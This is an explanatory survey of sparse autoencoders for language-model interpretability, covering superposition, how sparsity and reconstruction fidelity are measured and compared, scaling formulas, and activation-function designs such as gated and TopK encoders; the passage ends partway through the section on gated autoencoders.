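# The sparsity–fidelity frontier and automated interpretability scores for sparse autoencoders

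## What a sparse autoencoder does and why its quality is hard to measure

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model. That state is a long list of numbers with no obvious meaning. The SAE approximates it as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can recognise, such as Arabic script or legal vocabulary. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers judge an SAE mostly by how closely the sum matches the original numbers, given how few directions it uses, and by how well a written explanation of a direction predicts when the SAE uses it.

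### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which successive layers update. The numbers it computes in the process are called activations. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token's vector is called the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from this vector and adds its output back. In Pythia-70M, a small open model, the vector has 512 entries. Each layer contains a block of neurons called the MLP (multilayer perceptron), and each neuron computes a single number.

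Reading a model neuron by neuron is difficult because many neurons respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and they call a unit monosemantic if it responds to one coherent concept. The individual coordinates of the residual stream are even less suitable units to interpret. They have no special status, because one could rotate the whole space and adjust the surrounding weights to match without changing the model's outputs.

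The best-known explanation comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). They start from the idea that a model represents features, meaning properties of the input such as "this text is in French", and that each feature has its own direction in activation space. An activation is then the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by its strength. Superposition is the hypothesis that a model stores more features this way than it has dimensions. Only $n$ directions can be mutually perpendicular in $n$ dimensions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$.

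Their simplest demonstration squeezes five features into two numbers and then tries to get all five back:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

Here $W$ holds one two-dimensional direction per feature, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. When the features were present most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it represented four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

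Superposition also causes interference between features. In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so when only one feature is active, at strength 1, the readout for each neighbour is 0.31 instead of 0. A small negative bias removes this false signal, but it doesn't help when two features that are not neighbours are active together. Their directions add up to 0.62 times the direction between them, so the network detects the absent feature in that direction and misses the two that are present. Such collisions are rare if features are rarely active, which is why superposition is useful only for sparse features. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) repeats the set-up with equally important features and finds that, in general, the directions can stay perpendicular as long as there are no more represented features than dimensions. Beyond that, they have to overlap.

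The toy model shows that superposition can happen, but not that it is why real neurons respond to unrelated features. Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample with one on/off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model's average loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3$, about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss is $\ln 2$, about 0.7. Training therefore favours a neuron that fires for two unrelated features, even without superposition.

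In the autumn of 2026, several researchers disputed the premise that neurons mix unrelated concepts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay presented as a working hypothesis, Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" and estimates that roughly 90% of the poles in the model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report that most neurons in a related model have a single dominant role, though some are polysemantic. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons contribute to the output and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, objected that Cammarata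 defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely.

All of this concerns MLP neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, still expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater. The new results therefore weaken the case for learned directions in MLP neurons but have little effect on the case for them in the residual stream, where many SAEs are used.

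### From activation to latents and back

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation $x$ with $d$ entries into a longer list $z$ with $m$ entries, most of them zero. The decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each of the $m$ units in the middle is a latent. A latent has an activation value $z_i$, which changes with the input, and a fixed direction, the $i$-th column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. Together, the decoder directions form the dictionary, and $m$ is its width. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with widths from 512 to 131,072 on a layer of 512 neurons.

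In the original design, training minimises

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term grows with the reconstruction error. The second grows with the total activation of the latents and so pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity. The decoder directions have a fixed length because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by shrinking every $z_i$ and lengthening the directions to compensate.

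A made-up example with three dimensions and four latents shows the steps.

| Latent | Direction | Active on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | French text |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | legal text |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | cooking |
| 4 | (0.6, 0, −0.8) | computer code |

Suppose the encoder uses the same four directions as the decoder, with a bias of −0.5 on every latent and no decoder bias. A token in a French recipe produces the activation $x = (3, 0, 2)$. The dot products of $x$ with the four directions are 3, 0, 2 and 0.2. The 0.2 is interference, because the text contains no code but latent 4's direction overlaps with the directions in use. Subtracting 0.5 and setting negatives to zero leaves $z = (2.5, 0, 1.5, 0)$. The decoder adds 2.5 times direction 1 to 1.5 times direction 3 and gets $\hat{x} = (2.5, 0, 1.5)$.

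Two latents reconstruct the activation with a squared error of 0.5, compared with the activation's squared length of 13. The bias that kept latent 4 inactive also shrank the two correct values, so in this example the code is sparser but the reconstruction is less accurate.

The labels in the table's last column are guesses about the model. A latent is a unit of the SAE, and anyone can look up its direction and values. A feature is a property that the studied model supposedly represents, and a latent may or may not capture one. Much of the literature calls both "features", which makes it easy to assume that an SAE's latents match the model's features as intended. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) use separate symbols for the two in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They assume that every activation is a sparse sum of unknown ground-truth vectors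 $g_j$. The SAE learns vectors $f_k$, and it succeeds if every $g_j$ is close to some $f_k$.

### Origins

SAEs for language models took their present form in two papers from autumn 2023, which adapted sparse dictionary learning, a technique from the 1990s. Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs mainly on the residual streams of two small Pythia models. By an automated explanation score, their latents were on average more interpretable than the model's own coordinates, random directions or the directions found by two standard statistical decompositions. This advantage shrank with depth and nearly vanished in the last layer. Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer and examined some latents at length. One responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activated the latent and 98% of those that activated it strongly. An SAE trained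 on a second transformer that differed only in its random seed produced a latent whose activity correlated with this one's at 0.91.

### The missing answer key

The Arabic script example was easy to check because a simple rule identifies Arabic characters. Most latents have no such rule, and evaluating the dictionary as a whole is harder still. Scoring an SAE the way one scores an image classifier would require a list of the vectors $g_j$, which nobody has for any language model. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) gives this as the reason comparing SAEs is harder than most evaluation in machine learning.

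There is no settled definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three: any function of the input, any property that humans understand, or any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They leaned towards the last but admitted that it is slightly circular. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are just a convenient description after the fact, though they thought the matches between separately trained models suggested that features have some existence of their own. If features are only a description, there may be no true set of features to check an autoencoder against.

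Studying the activations alone more closely would not settle the matter either. In the pentagon, the sum of two non-neighbouring directions is the same vector as 0.62 times the direction between them, so both decompositions are exact. A sparsity penalty favours the one with a single latent, which is the wrong choice if the two outer features were present instead.

Synthetic data avoids this problem. An experimenter can choose the feature directions, generate activations from them, train an SAE on those activations and check which directions it recovered. Chanin does this with a synthetic model that has 16,384 known directions. How well the results apply to real models depends on how closely those models resemble the synthetic one, which is uncertain. Synthetic features also have no verbal meaning, so Chanin could not use them to test explanation scores.

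Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number to guide their training but found none satisfactory. They tried minimising the total information in the SAE and its data, but that total did not generally track how interpretable the latents seemed. Instead, they inspected latents by hand, counted how often latents fired, checked the reconstruction error, and used toy models with known features.

Researchers mostly judge SAEs by what they can compute at scale. They train SAEs for sparsity and reconstruction, then have a language model write an explanation of each sampled latent and score the explanation by how well it predicts the latent's activity. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) doubted that the usual tests were enough and added others in *SAEBench*, a suite of eight evaluations. They were blunter in their announcement of the suite than in the paper, writing that "we don't know how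 to measure how good an SAE is".

### Faithfulness, interpretability and their proxies

Karvonen and colleagues describe the ideal SAE as one that breaks activations into interpretable units that faithfully represent the network's internal state. Interpretability and faithfulness are separate requirements.

A decomposition is faithful if it reflects what the model represents and computes. This is a stricter requirement than reconstruction fidelity, which measures only how close $\hat{x}$ is to $x$, or how little the model's predictions suffer when $\hat{x}$ replaces $x$. An SAE is trained on activations without any information about how the rest of the network uses them. Bricken and colleagues therefore warned that latents could in theory reflect patterns in the training text that play no part in the network's function. To rule this out for the Arabic latent, they removed its contribution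 and found that the model's predictions of Arabic text got worse.

A latent is interpretable if a person can correctly say what it responds to. *Position* (2025), which recommends SAEs for discovering unknown concepts, requires the latent's values to correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept described in ordinary language.

A decomposition can be interpretable or faithful without being both. In the French recipe example, the model's later layers might use French and cooking separately, with French determining the language of the next word and cooking determining its subject. Suppose a single latent pointing along (3, 0, 2), active only on French recipes, replaced latents 1 and 3. The new decomposition would be interpretable, because the latent is easy to describe and the description predicts its activity. It would also rebuild the activation exactly, using one latent where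 the first dictionary needed two. But it would be unfaithful, because the model does not treat French recipes as a unit, and deleting the latent to remove the French would also remove the cooking.

For the opposite case, Elhage and colleagues imagine that AlphaFold, a model that predicts protein structures, has discovered a chemical structure that humans do not yet understand. A latent that tracked this structure perfectly would be faithful, but nobody could write an explanation for it.

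Researchers can't measure either property directly, so they use proxies. The usual proxy for faithfulness is reconstruction at a given sparsity. If activations are sparse sums of feature directions, as they would be under superposition, then a dictionary that rebuilds them from few latents has probably found those directions. Cunningham and colleagues cite earlier theory and experiments in which a sparsity penalty did recover the features that generated the data. But the argument depends on its premise about activations, and even if the premise holds, an SAE can score well without being faithful. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could in theory act as a lookup table, giving every activation its own latent and reconstructing perfectly with one active latent at a time.

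The explanation score is the usual proxy for interpretability. It measures how well a language model that sees only the explanation can predict where the latent is active. If the predictions are good, the explanation has presumably captured what the latent responds to. But the score also depends on the language model that writes the explanation. Cunningham and colleagues noted that the models of 2023 sometimes missed patterns that depend on the previous or next token, so a low score could reflect a weak explainer as easily as a latent that is hard to interpret.

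According to Chanin, a good proxy for SAE quality should rise with true quality wherever true quality is known, and should not fall as training proceeds. It should give the same SAE the same score twice, separate different SAEs by more than its own noise, and rank them the same way when arbitrary settings change. Only experiments can show whether the two standard measurements meet these criteria. When a new SAE design scores better on one of them, it may match what the model represents more closely, be easier for people to understand, or have a higher score without either improvement.

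## Measuring sparsity and reconstruction and plotting one against the other

The usual proxy for an SAE's faithfulness is its reconstruction at a given sparsity. Sparsity is how few latents the SAE uses, and reconstruction is how closely its output matches the original activation. Researchers measure both in several ways, and the choice of metric can make the same SAE look nearly perfect or mediocre.

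### Sparsity

The standard measure of sparsity is L0, the number of non-zero latents averaged over inputs:

$$L_0 = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\#\{i : z_i(x) \neq 0\}\big]$$

In the French recipe example, the latent values were (2.5, 0, 1.5, 0). Two are nonzero, so the token contributes 2 to the average. L1 instead adds up the sizes of the values, which gives 4.

The original SAE design uses L1 in training because a tiny change to the weights almost never changes L0, the number of active latents, so L0 has no useful gradient. But L1 is a poor measure of sparsity. The latent values (2, 2, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both have an L1 of 4, though the second set has twice as many active latents. L1 also depends on the length of the decoder directions, so the original design fixes that length. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, note that L1 also penalises a latent for being strongly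 active, even when the strong value is correct. Papers therefore report L0, whatever penalty they train with.

L0 is an average over tokens, so an SAE with an L0 of 50 might use 50 latents on every token, or 10 on most tokens and several hundred on a few. L0 also doesn't depend on how the activity is spread over the dictionary. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents each, and fewer than 0.06% of those latents were active on more than a tenth of tokens. But 0.06% of the dictionary is almost 80 latents, and 80 latents that each fire on a tenth of tokens add 8 to L0.

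### Reconstruction error and explained variance

The most direct measure of fidelity is the mean squared error, $\mathbb{E}\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2$. (Some code also divides by the number of dimensions.) It was 0.5 for the recipe token. Whether 0.5 is a lot depends on how large the activations are, and their size can vary by orders of magnitude between layers. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) removes the scale by dividing by the error of always predicting the mean activation $\bar{x}$:

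$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\|x-\bar{x}\|_2^2}, \qquad \text{explained variance} = 1-\mathrm{FVU}$$

If the mean activation were (1, 1, 1), predicting it for the recipe token would give a squared error of 6. If the SAE's squared error were 0.5 and the baseline error were 6 on every token, the FVU would be 0.5/6, or 0.083, and the SAE would explain about 92% of the variance. Explained variance is negative when an SAE's reconstructions have a larger squared error than predicting the mean.

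Because FVU adds up squared errors over all directions, the directions with the most variance dominate it. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show how far this can go. Many language models produce massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few token positions. These can put nearly all the variance along a single direction, the first principal component. If $w_1$ is that direction's share of the variance, then

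$$\mathrm{FVU} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{first}} + (1-w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

Their SAEs reconstructed the first component almost exactly, so the first term was close to zero and the total understated the error in the other components by a factor of about $1/(1-w_1)$. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the other components made up only about 0.11% of the variance. The SAEs failed to explain 33% of that, but this was only 0.04% of the total variance, so their explained variance was 99.96%.

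The problem affects some published SAEs much more than others. Delisle and Tan compared the error outside the first component with the total for several releases. The median ratio was between 1.02 and 1.05 for three older suites, so the usual number is sound for them. It was 2.1 for Google's Gemma Scope 2 and 98.8 for *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a suite from the team behind the Qwen models. However, the Qwen team removed activations with extreme norms before training. When Delisle and Tan removed about 0.8% of activations in the layers they tested, the ratio there fell to about 1.03. Two papers can therefore report very different explained variances for the same SAE just because they average over different tokens.

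Rescaling the activations can also change the results. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, centred each activation and scaled it to unit length before measuring error, so tokens with huge activations counted no more than others. Delisle and Tan found that one of that paper's GPT-2 dictionaries had a ratio of 1.03 in the rescaled space and 10.9 in the original one.

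### The rise in the model's loss

Even a well-normalised squared error treats all directions alike, whether or not the rest of the model uses them. An error along a direction that later layers ignore costs as much as one of the same size along a direction they depend on. Researchers therefore also run the model with $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$, which they call splicing in the SAE, and measure how much worse it predicts text:

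$$\Delta = \mathrm{CE}(\hat{x}) - \mathrm{CE}(x)$$

CE is the cross-entropy loss, the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the correct next token. If CE rises by 0.2, the geometric mean of this probability over tokens falls to $e^{-0.2}$, or about 82%, of its former value.

The rise in loss can hide changes that cancel out, since the spliced model may predict some tokens better than before and others worse. Some papers therefore also report the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

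$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\hat{p}) = \sum_v p(v)\ln\frac{p(v)}{\hat{p}(v)},$$

where $p$ and $\hat{p}$ are the original and spliced models' probabilities for each possible next token $v$. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Both measures are averages, so a serious failure on rare inputs hardly moves them, and both concern the model's outputs, which could stay the same even if the computation behind them changed.

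The rise in loss also depends on the SAE's position in the model. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, found a consistently larger rise for SAEs on the residual stream than for SAEs on the outputs of MLP or attention layers, even though FVU was roughly the same in all three places. One likely reason is that an SAE on the residual stream replaces everything the later layers receive, while an SAE on an MLP's output replaces only one contribution to it. But He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, found that attention SAEs preserved the model's performance worst among the SAEs they trained on the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models. The two teams also took attention activations at different points, before the layer's final linear map in Gemma and after it in Qwen3.

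### Why "loss recovered" flatters

A rise of 0.2 is hard to judge without something to compare it with. Many papers convert it into a percentage called loss recovered. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives the definition, which goes back to Bricken and colleagues. The baseline is zero ablation, which means replacing the activation with a vector of zeros:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{\mathrm{CE}(0)-\mathrm{CE}(\hat{x})}{\mathrm{CE}(0)-\mathrm{CE}(x)}$$

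A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and an SAE that always outputs zeros scores 0%.

Suppose a model has a loss of 3.0, which rises to 12.0 with the activation zeroed and to 3.2 with the SAE spliced in. Loss recovered is then (12.0 − 3.2)/(12.0 − 3.0), or 98%. The score is high mainly because the baseline is so bad. Zeroing the residual stream destroys everything the earlier layers computed, including the identity of the current token. A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.8, which is better than the zero-ablated model in this example. An SAE that raised the loss by 1.0, cutting the typical probability of the correct token to 37% of its original value, would still score 89%.

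The percentage also depends on the baseline, even when the damage is the same. If the same SAE were applied to a component that the model could almost do without, so that zeroing it raised the loss only to 3.5, the same spliced loss of 3.2 would count as 60% recovered. Percentages from different layers or components are therefore not comparable. Within one layer of one model, the two unspliced losses are constant, so loss recovered ranks SAEs in the same order as the rise in loss does, though it still misleads about the size of the damage.

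Gao and colleagues also proposed measuring fidelity by how much compute it would take to train a model to the same loss as the spliced one. Their largest SAE, with 16 million latents trained on GPT-4's residual stream, recovered 98.2% of the loss by the zero-ablation measure. But with this SAE spliced in, GPT-4's loss was only what would be expected of a model trained with 10% of its compute.

Both numbers correctly describe the same gap in loss. Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a small gap in loss corresponds to a large gap in compute, and the 10% figure may sound worse than the spliced model would seem in use. Still, the compute measure compares the spliced model with a working language model rather than one whose activations have been removed. Its main drawback is that it requires knowing how loss depends on compute for that model, and few people outside the company that trained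 it have those figures.

Loss recovered is still a common metric. Karvonen and colleagues include it in SAEBench with the zero-ablation baseline, and *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same formula as its main check on the model's behaviour. Rajamanoharan and colleagues and the Gemma Scope 2 team instead report the increase in loss itself.

### Drawing the frontier

With a given training method and width, allowing more active latents reduces sparsity but normally improves reconstruction, so neither measurement is very informative without the other. Researchers therefore plot one against the other, and the resulting curve estimates the sparsity–fidelity frontier.

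*Jumping Ahead* illustrates the procedure. Rajamanoharan and colleagues fixed the model (Gemma 2 9B), the layer, the type of activation and the width, then trained a series of SAEs of each design at different sparsity settings. The setting is the weight $\lambda$ on the sparsity penalty in some designs and $k$, the number of latents allowed to be active, in others. Each SAE trained on 8 billion tokens, by which point all the training curves had levelled off. They measured L0 and the rise in loss for every SAE on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, excluding special tokens such as the start-of-text token. Each SAE gives one point on the plot, and the points for one design form its curve.

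Gao and colleagues also tried training one SAE and changing $k$ afterwards, which would take less compute than training one for each value. Reconstruction improved slightly at values a little above the training $k$, then got substantially worse as $k$ rose further. An SAE trained with a single $k$ therefore cannot trace the curve at larger values.

Designs that use $\lambda$ are also difficult to compare at a fixed L0, because nobody knows in advance which $\lambda$ will produce an L0 of exactly 128. Gao and colleagues interpolated linearly between neighbouring SAEs on a plot with logarithmic axes. For example, if two SAEs have L0s of 100 and 200 and errors of 0.25 and 0.20, then 128 lies 36% of the way from 100 to 200 on a logarithmic scale. The estimated error lies 36% of the way from ln 0.25 to ln 0.20, which gives 0.231. Some newer training losses avoid most of this difficulty by penalising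 the distance from a chosen L0.

A curve drawn this way shows what a particular training recipe achieved, which may be worse than what the design could achieve. A common reason is that training was too short. In Gao and colleagues' experiments on GPT-4, the number of tokens an SAE needed to converge grew roughly as its width to the power 0.65, so each doubling of the width required about 57% more data. If every SAE gets the same number of tokens, the wide ones may stop training too early, and the curve will then show a higher error than they could have reached.

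### When one curve beats another

One curve dominates another if its error is no higher at any L0 and lower at one or more. The following FVUs are invented, and they compare three methods using autoencoders of the same width.

| L0 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Method A | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Method B | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Method C | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.22 |

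Method A dominates method B, but comparing one SAE from each might not show this. If A's SAE had an L0 of 40 and an error of 0.30, and B's had an L0 of 80 and an error of 0.27, A's would be sparser and B's would have the lower error. From those two points alone, either method could be better. Even if one SAE were sparser and had lower error, the curves could cross elsewhere, as those of A and C do. C is better up to an L0 of 40 and A is better from 80 upwards, so the choice between them depends on how sparse the SAE needs to be.

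The choice of fidelity measure for the vertical axis can also matter. Gao and colleagues found that their TopK design, which keeps only the $k$ largest latents, improved on earlier designs more when they measured the model's loss than when they measured squared error. Results also vary randomly between training runs, so a gap between two curves is not evidence that the methods differ if it is smaller than the spread between runs of the same method. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* therefore shows the range across random seeds.

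The comparison stops being useful at high L0. When as many latents are active as the activation has dimensions, exact reconstruction is easy, so it provides little information about the directions used. Karvonen and colleagues call the curve "necessary but not sufficient" for judging SAEs, because a slightly better trade-off does not necessarily mean a better representation.

### A formula for the frontier, and why width matters

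Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the errors of the TopK SAEs they trained on GPT-4. It predicts the normalised squared error (the FVU of the rescaled activations) from the width $n$ and the number of active latents $k$:

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50\,+\,0.26\ln k\,-\,0.017\ln n\,-\,0.042\ln k\,\ln n} + e^{-1.32\,-\,0.085\ln k}$$

The first term shrinks as the dictionary gets wider. The second depends only on $k$ and sets a floor that extra width does not lower.

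For a width of $n=131{,}072$ and $k=32$, $\ln n$ is 11.78 and $\ln k$ is 3.47. The first exponent is then −1.51 and the second is −1.61, so the first term is 0.220 and the second is 0.199. The first two rows below have the same width, so they are two points on one frontier.

| Width $n$ | $k$ | First term | Floor | Predicted error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 131,072 | 32 | 0.220 | 0.199 | 0.419 |
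| 131,072 | 128 | 0.159 | 0.177 | 0.336 |
| 16,777,216 | 32 | 0.100 | 0.199 | 0.299 |

Quadrupling the number of active latents cuts the error by about a fifth. Because the coefficient of $\ln k\,\ln n$ is negative, increasing the width reduces the error more when $k$ is larger. Doubling the width reduces the first term by 11% at $k=32$ and by 14% at $k=128$.

The third row shows why one shouldn't compare errors across widths. By this formula, an SAE with 16 million latents and $k=32$ reconstructs better than one with 131,072 latents and $k=128$, though it uses a quarter as many latents at a time. At $k=32$, about 2.4 million latents would be enough to match the smaller SAE's error. Someone who tested a new design at the larger width against an old one at the smaller width could easily mistake the effect of width for an advantage of the design.

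Gao and colleagues explain that a wider dictionary is a looser bottleneck. Identifying which 32 latents are active takes about 426 bits in a dictionary of 131,072 latents and about 650 bits in one of 16.8 million, not counting the bits needed to record their values. Two SAEs with the same L0 but different widths therefore pass different amounts of information to the decoder. Gao and colleagues conclude that comparing squared error across widths is unfair, because the aim is to obtain good latents and a wide SAE can reach a low error more easily.

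The paper states that the formula holds only for small $k$. It also can't hold for unlimited width, because it puts a floor of 0.199 under the error of every SAE with $k=32$, and an infinitely wide lookup table would have no error. The floor describes only the SAEs the researchers trained. The formula applies to one layer of GPT-4, and larger models in the same family needed more latents to reach the same error at a fixed $k$.

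### How recent releases report it

Suites of ready-made SAEs have to cover many layers and models, so they tend to have few points on each curve. For Gemma Scope 2, one of the more complete suites, McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs on five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They released SAEs for the residual stream at four layers of each model, with widths from about 16,000 to 1 million latents and target L0s of 10, 50 and 150. They plot FVU and the rise in loss against L0 at fixed widths, and fidelity improved with more active latents and with wider dictionaries. Delisle and Tan found a ratio of 2.1 for this suite, so an FVU of 0.10 would typically correspond to an FVU of about 0.21 outside the first principal component.

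He and colleagues report two points per curve for Qwen3-1.7B, with target L0s of 80 and 160 at widths of about 16,000 and 65,000. Averaged over layers, doubling L0 hardly changed the explained variance but generally improved the model's loss. Massive activations might explain the difference, because explained variance has little room to rise when a single direction dominates it. The Qwen team found extreme activations especially often in Qwen3-1.7B, mostly at the first token. Two points show the direction of the trade-off but not the shape of the curve, and averaging hides differences between layers. On the residual stream and the MLP outputs, the SAEs preserved the model's performance well in the first two layers, much worse in the next few and gradually better after that.

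He and colleagues found that the wider SAEs had unusually low explained variance on the second layer's attention output (counting from zero), and that on attention outputs generally they preserved the model's performance less reliably than the narrower ones at the same L0. This cannot be a property of the frontier itself, because a wider SAE could match a narrower one by leaving its extra latents unused, so its best achievable reconstruction error is never higher. They suggest that the larger dictionary split stable latents into less consistent pieces and was harder to optimise.

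*Qwen-Scope* provides SAEs with $k=50$ and $k=100$. For the dense models, both have the same width, so they give two points on one curve. For the two mixture-of-experts models, the $k=50$ SAEs have about 32,000 latents and the $k=100$ SAEs about 128,000. If the $k=100$ SAEs reconstruct better, this comparison can't separate the effect of more active latents from that of a wider dictionary.

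## How ReLU, gated, TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders choose which latents are active

In 2024 researchers moved the frontier mainly by changing the encoder's activation function. The encoder multiplies the activation by its weights and adds a bias, which gives every latent a number called its pre-activation. The activation function then sets most of these numbers to zero. All the designs use the same kind of decoder, but they differ in which numbers the activation function keeps, whether it alters them, and how training sets the cut-off.

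The table applies each function to the same four invented pre-activations, (3.0, 1.2, 0.4, −0.5).

| Activation function | Rule | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | Set negative values to zero | (3.0, 1.2, 0.4, 0) |
| ReLU with lower biases | Subtract 0.5, then set negative values to zero | (2.5, 0.7, 0, 0) |
| Gated | Keep a value if its latent's gate is open (here, above 0.5) | (3.0, 1.2, 0, 0) |
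| TopK, $k=2$ | Keep the two largest values | (3.0, 1.2, 0, 0) |
| BatchTopK, $k=2$ | Keep the four largest values from this token and another with pre-activations (0.9, 0.3, 0.2, −0.1) | (3.0, 1.2, 0.4, 0) |
| JumpReLU | Keep a value above its latent's own threshold (here 0.5, 1.5, 0.3 and 0.5) | (3.0, 0, 0.4, 0) |

If the 0.4 is interference, plain ReLU still keeps it. Lower biases remove it but also reduce the two correct values by 0.5, as happened with the French recipe token. The gated and TopK encoders drop the 0.4 and leave the larger values unchanged. BatchTopK keeps it only because the other token has few larger values, and JumpReLU keeps it because that latent has a low threshold.

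### ReLU and shrinkage

The original design relies on the L1 penalty to make most pre-activations negative, and the penalty has a side effect. Take a single latent whose direction has length 1, and let $x$ be the activation's component along that direction. Training looks for the value $f \ge 0$ that minimises

$$(x-f)^2 + \lambda f$$

The derivative of the loss with respect to $f$, $-2(x-f)+\lambda$, is zero at $f = x - \lambda/2$. If $x$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$, the best value of $f$ is 0. With $\lambda = 1$ and $x = 1$, the latent's value is 0.5, although a value of 1 would reconstruct the activation perfectly. Researchers call this systematic underestimate shrinkage.

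The latent stays inactive below a cut-off of $\lambda/2$, and every value above the cut-off is reduced by the same amount. Raising $\lambda$ to get a sparser code therefore also makes the strong latents less accurate. A fixed penalty of $\lambda$ for each active latent, whatever its value, would not have this effect. The loss would be $x^2$ for $f=0$ and $\lambda$ for $f=x$, so the best rule is to keep $x$ whole if it exceeds $\sqrt{\lambda}$ and set it to zero otherwise. The later designs are different ways of approximating this rule with gradient-based training, which cannot optimise a fixed penalty directly.

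With thousands of overlapping latents the algebra is less tidy, but shrinkage is easy to detect in trained SAEs. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* measures it with

$$\gamma = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,[\hat{x}\cdot x]}$$

Dividing every reconstruction by $\gamma$ gives the lowest squared error that rescaling can achieve, so $\gamma$ is 1 without shrinkage and below 1 with it. In the one-latent example, $\gamma = 0.25/0.5 = 0.5$. For ReLU SAEs on the MLP neurons of a one-layer language model, $\gamma$ was below 1 and fell further as $\lambda$ rose.

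Gao and colleagues found the same bias with a different method. They recorded which latents an SAE activated on each input, froze the decoder, and searched for the values of those latents that best reconstructed the input. The best values were larger on average than the encoder's own for ReLU SAEs, but not for TopK SAEs. Using them improved reconstruction in both designs but closed only part of the gap between the two. The search changed only the latents' values, so the rest of the gap must come from ReLU SAEs selecting worse latents or learning worse directions.

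### Gated SAEs

A gated SAE uses one part of the encoder to determine whether a latent is active and another to determine its value:

$$z = \mathbb{1}\big[W_{\text{gate}}(x-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{gate}}>0\big]\odot \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{mag}}(x-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{mag}}\big)$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 where the condition holds and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The sparsity penalty applies only to the gate, so it does not push the values down.

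The gate is hard to train because its output jumps from 0 to 1 and is flat on either side, which leaves no gradient to follow. The training loss therefore works with the gate's pre-activations, $\pi_{\text{gate}}$, from before the jump:

$$\|x-\hat{x}(z)\|_2^2 \;+\; \lambda\,\|\mathrm{ReLU}(\pi_{\text{gate}})\|_1 \;+\; \|x-\hat{x}_{\text{frozen}}(\mathrm{ReLU}(\pi_{\text{gate}}))\|_2^2$$

A gated autoencoder's loss adds the ordinary reconstruction error, an L1 penalty that pushes gates closed, and an auxiliary error that keeps useful gates open. The auxiliary term treats the gate's pre-activations as latent values and measures how well they reconstruct the activation. It uses a frozen copy of the decoder so that these values, which the L1 penalty shrinks, cannot distort the dictionary. When the researchers let the auxiliary term update the decoder too, the sparsity–fidelity frontier got worse.

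Using two separate encoders would increase a gated SAE's parameter count by 50%. To avoid this, the gate and the magnitude path share their directions, with row $i$ of $W_{\text{mag}}$ equal to $e^{r_i}$ times row $i$ of $W_{\text{gate}}$. Separate encoders performed slightly worse than this shared version.

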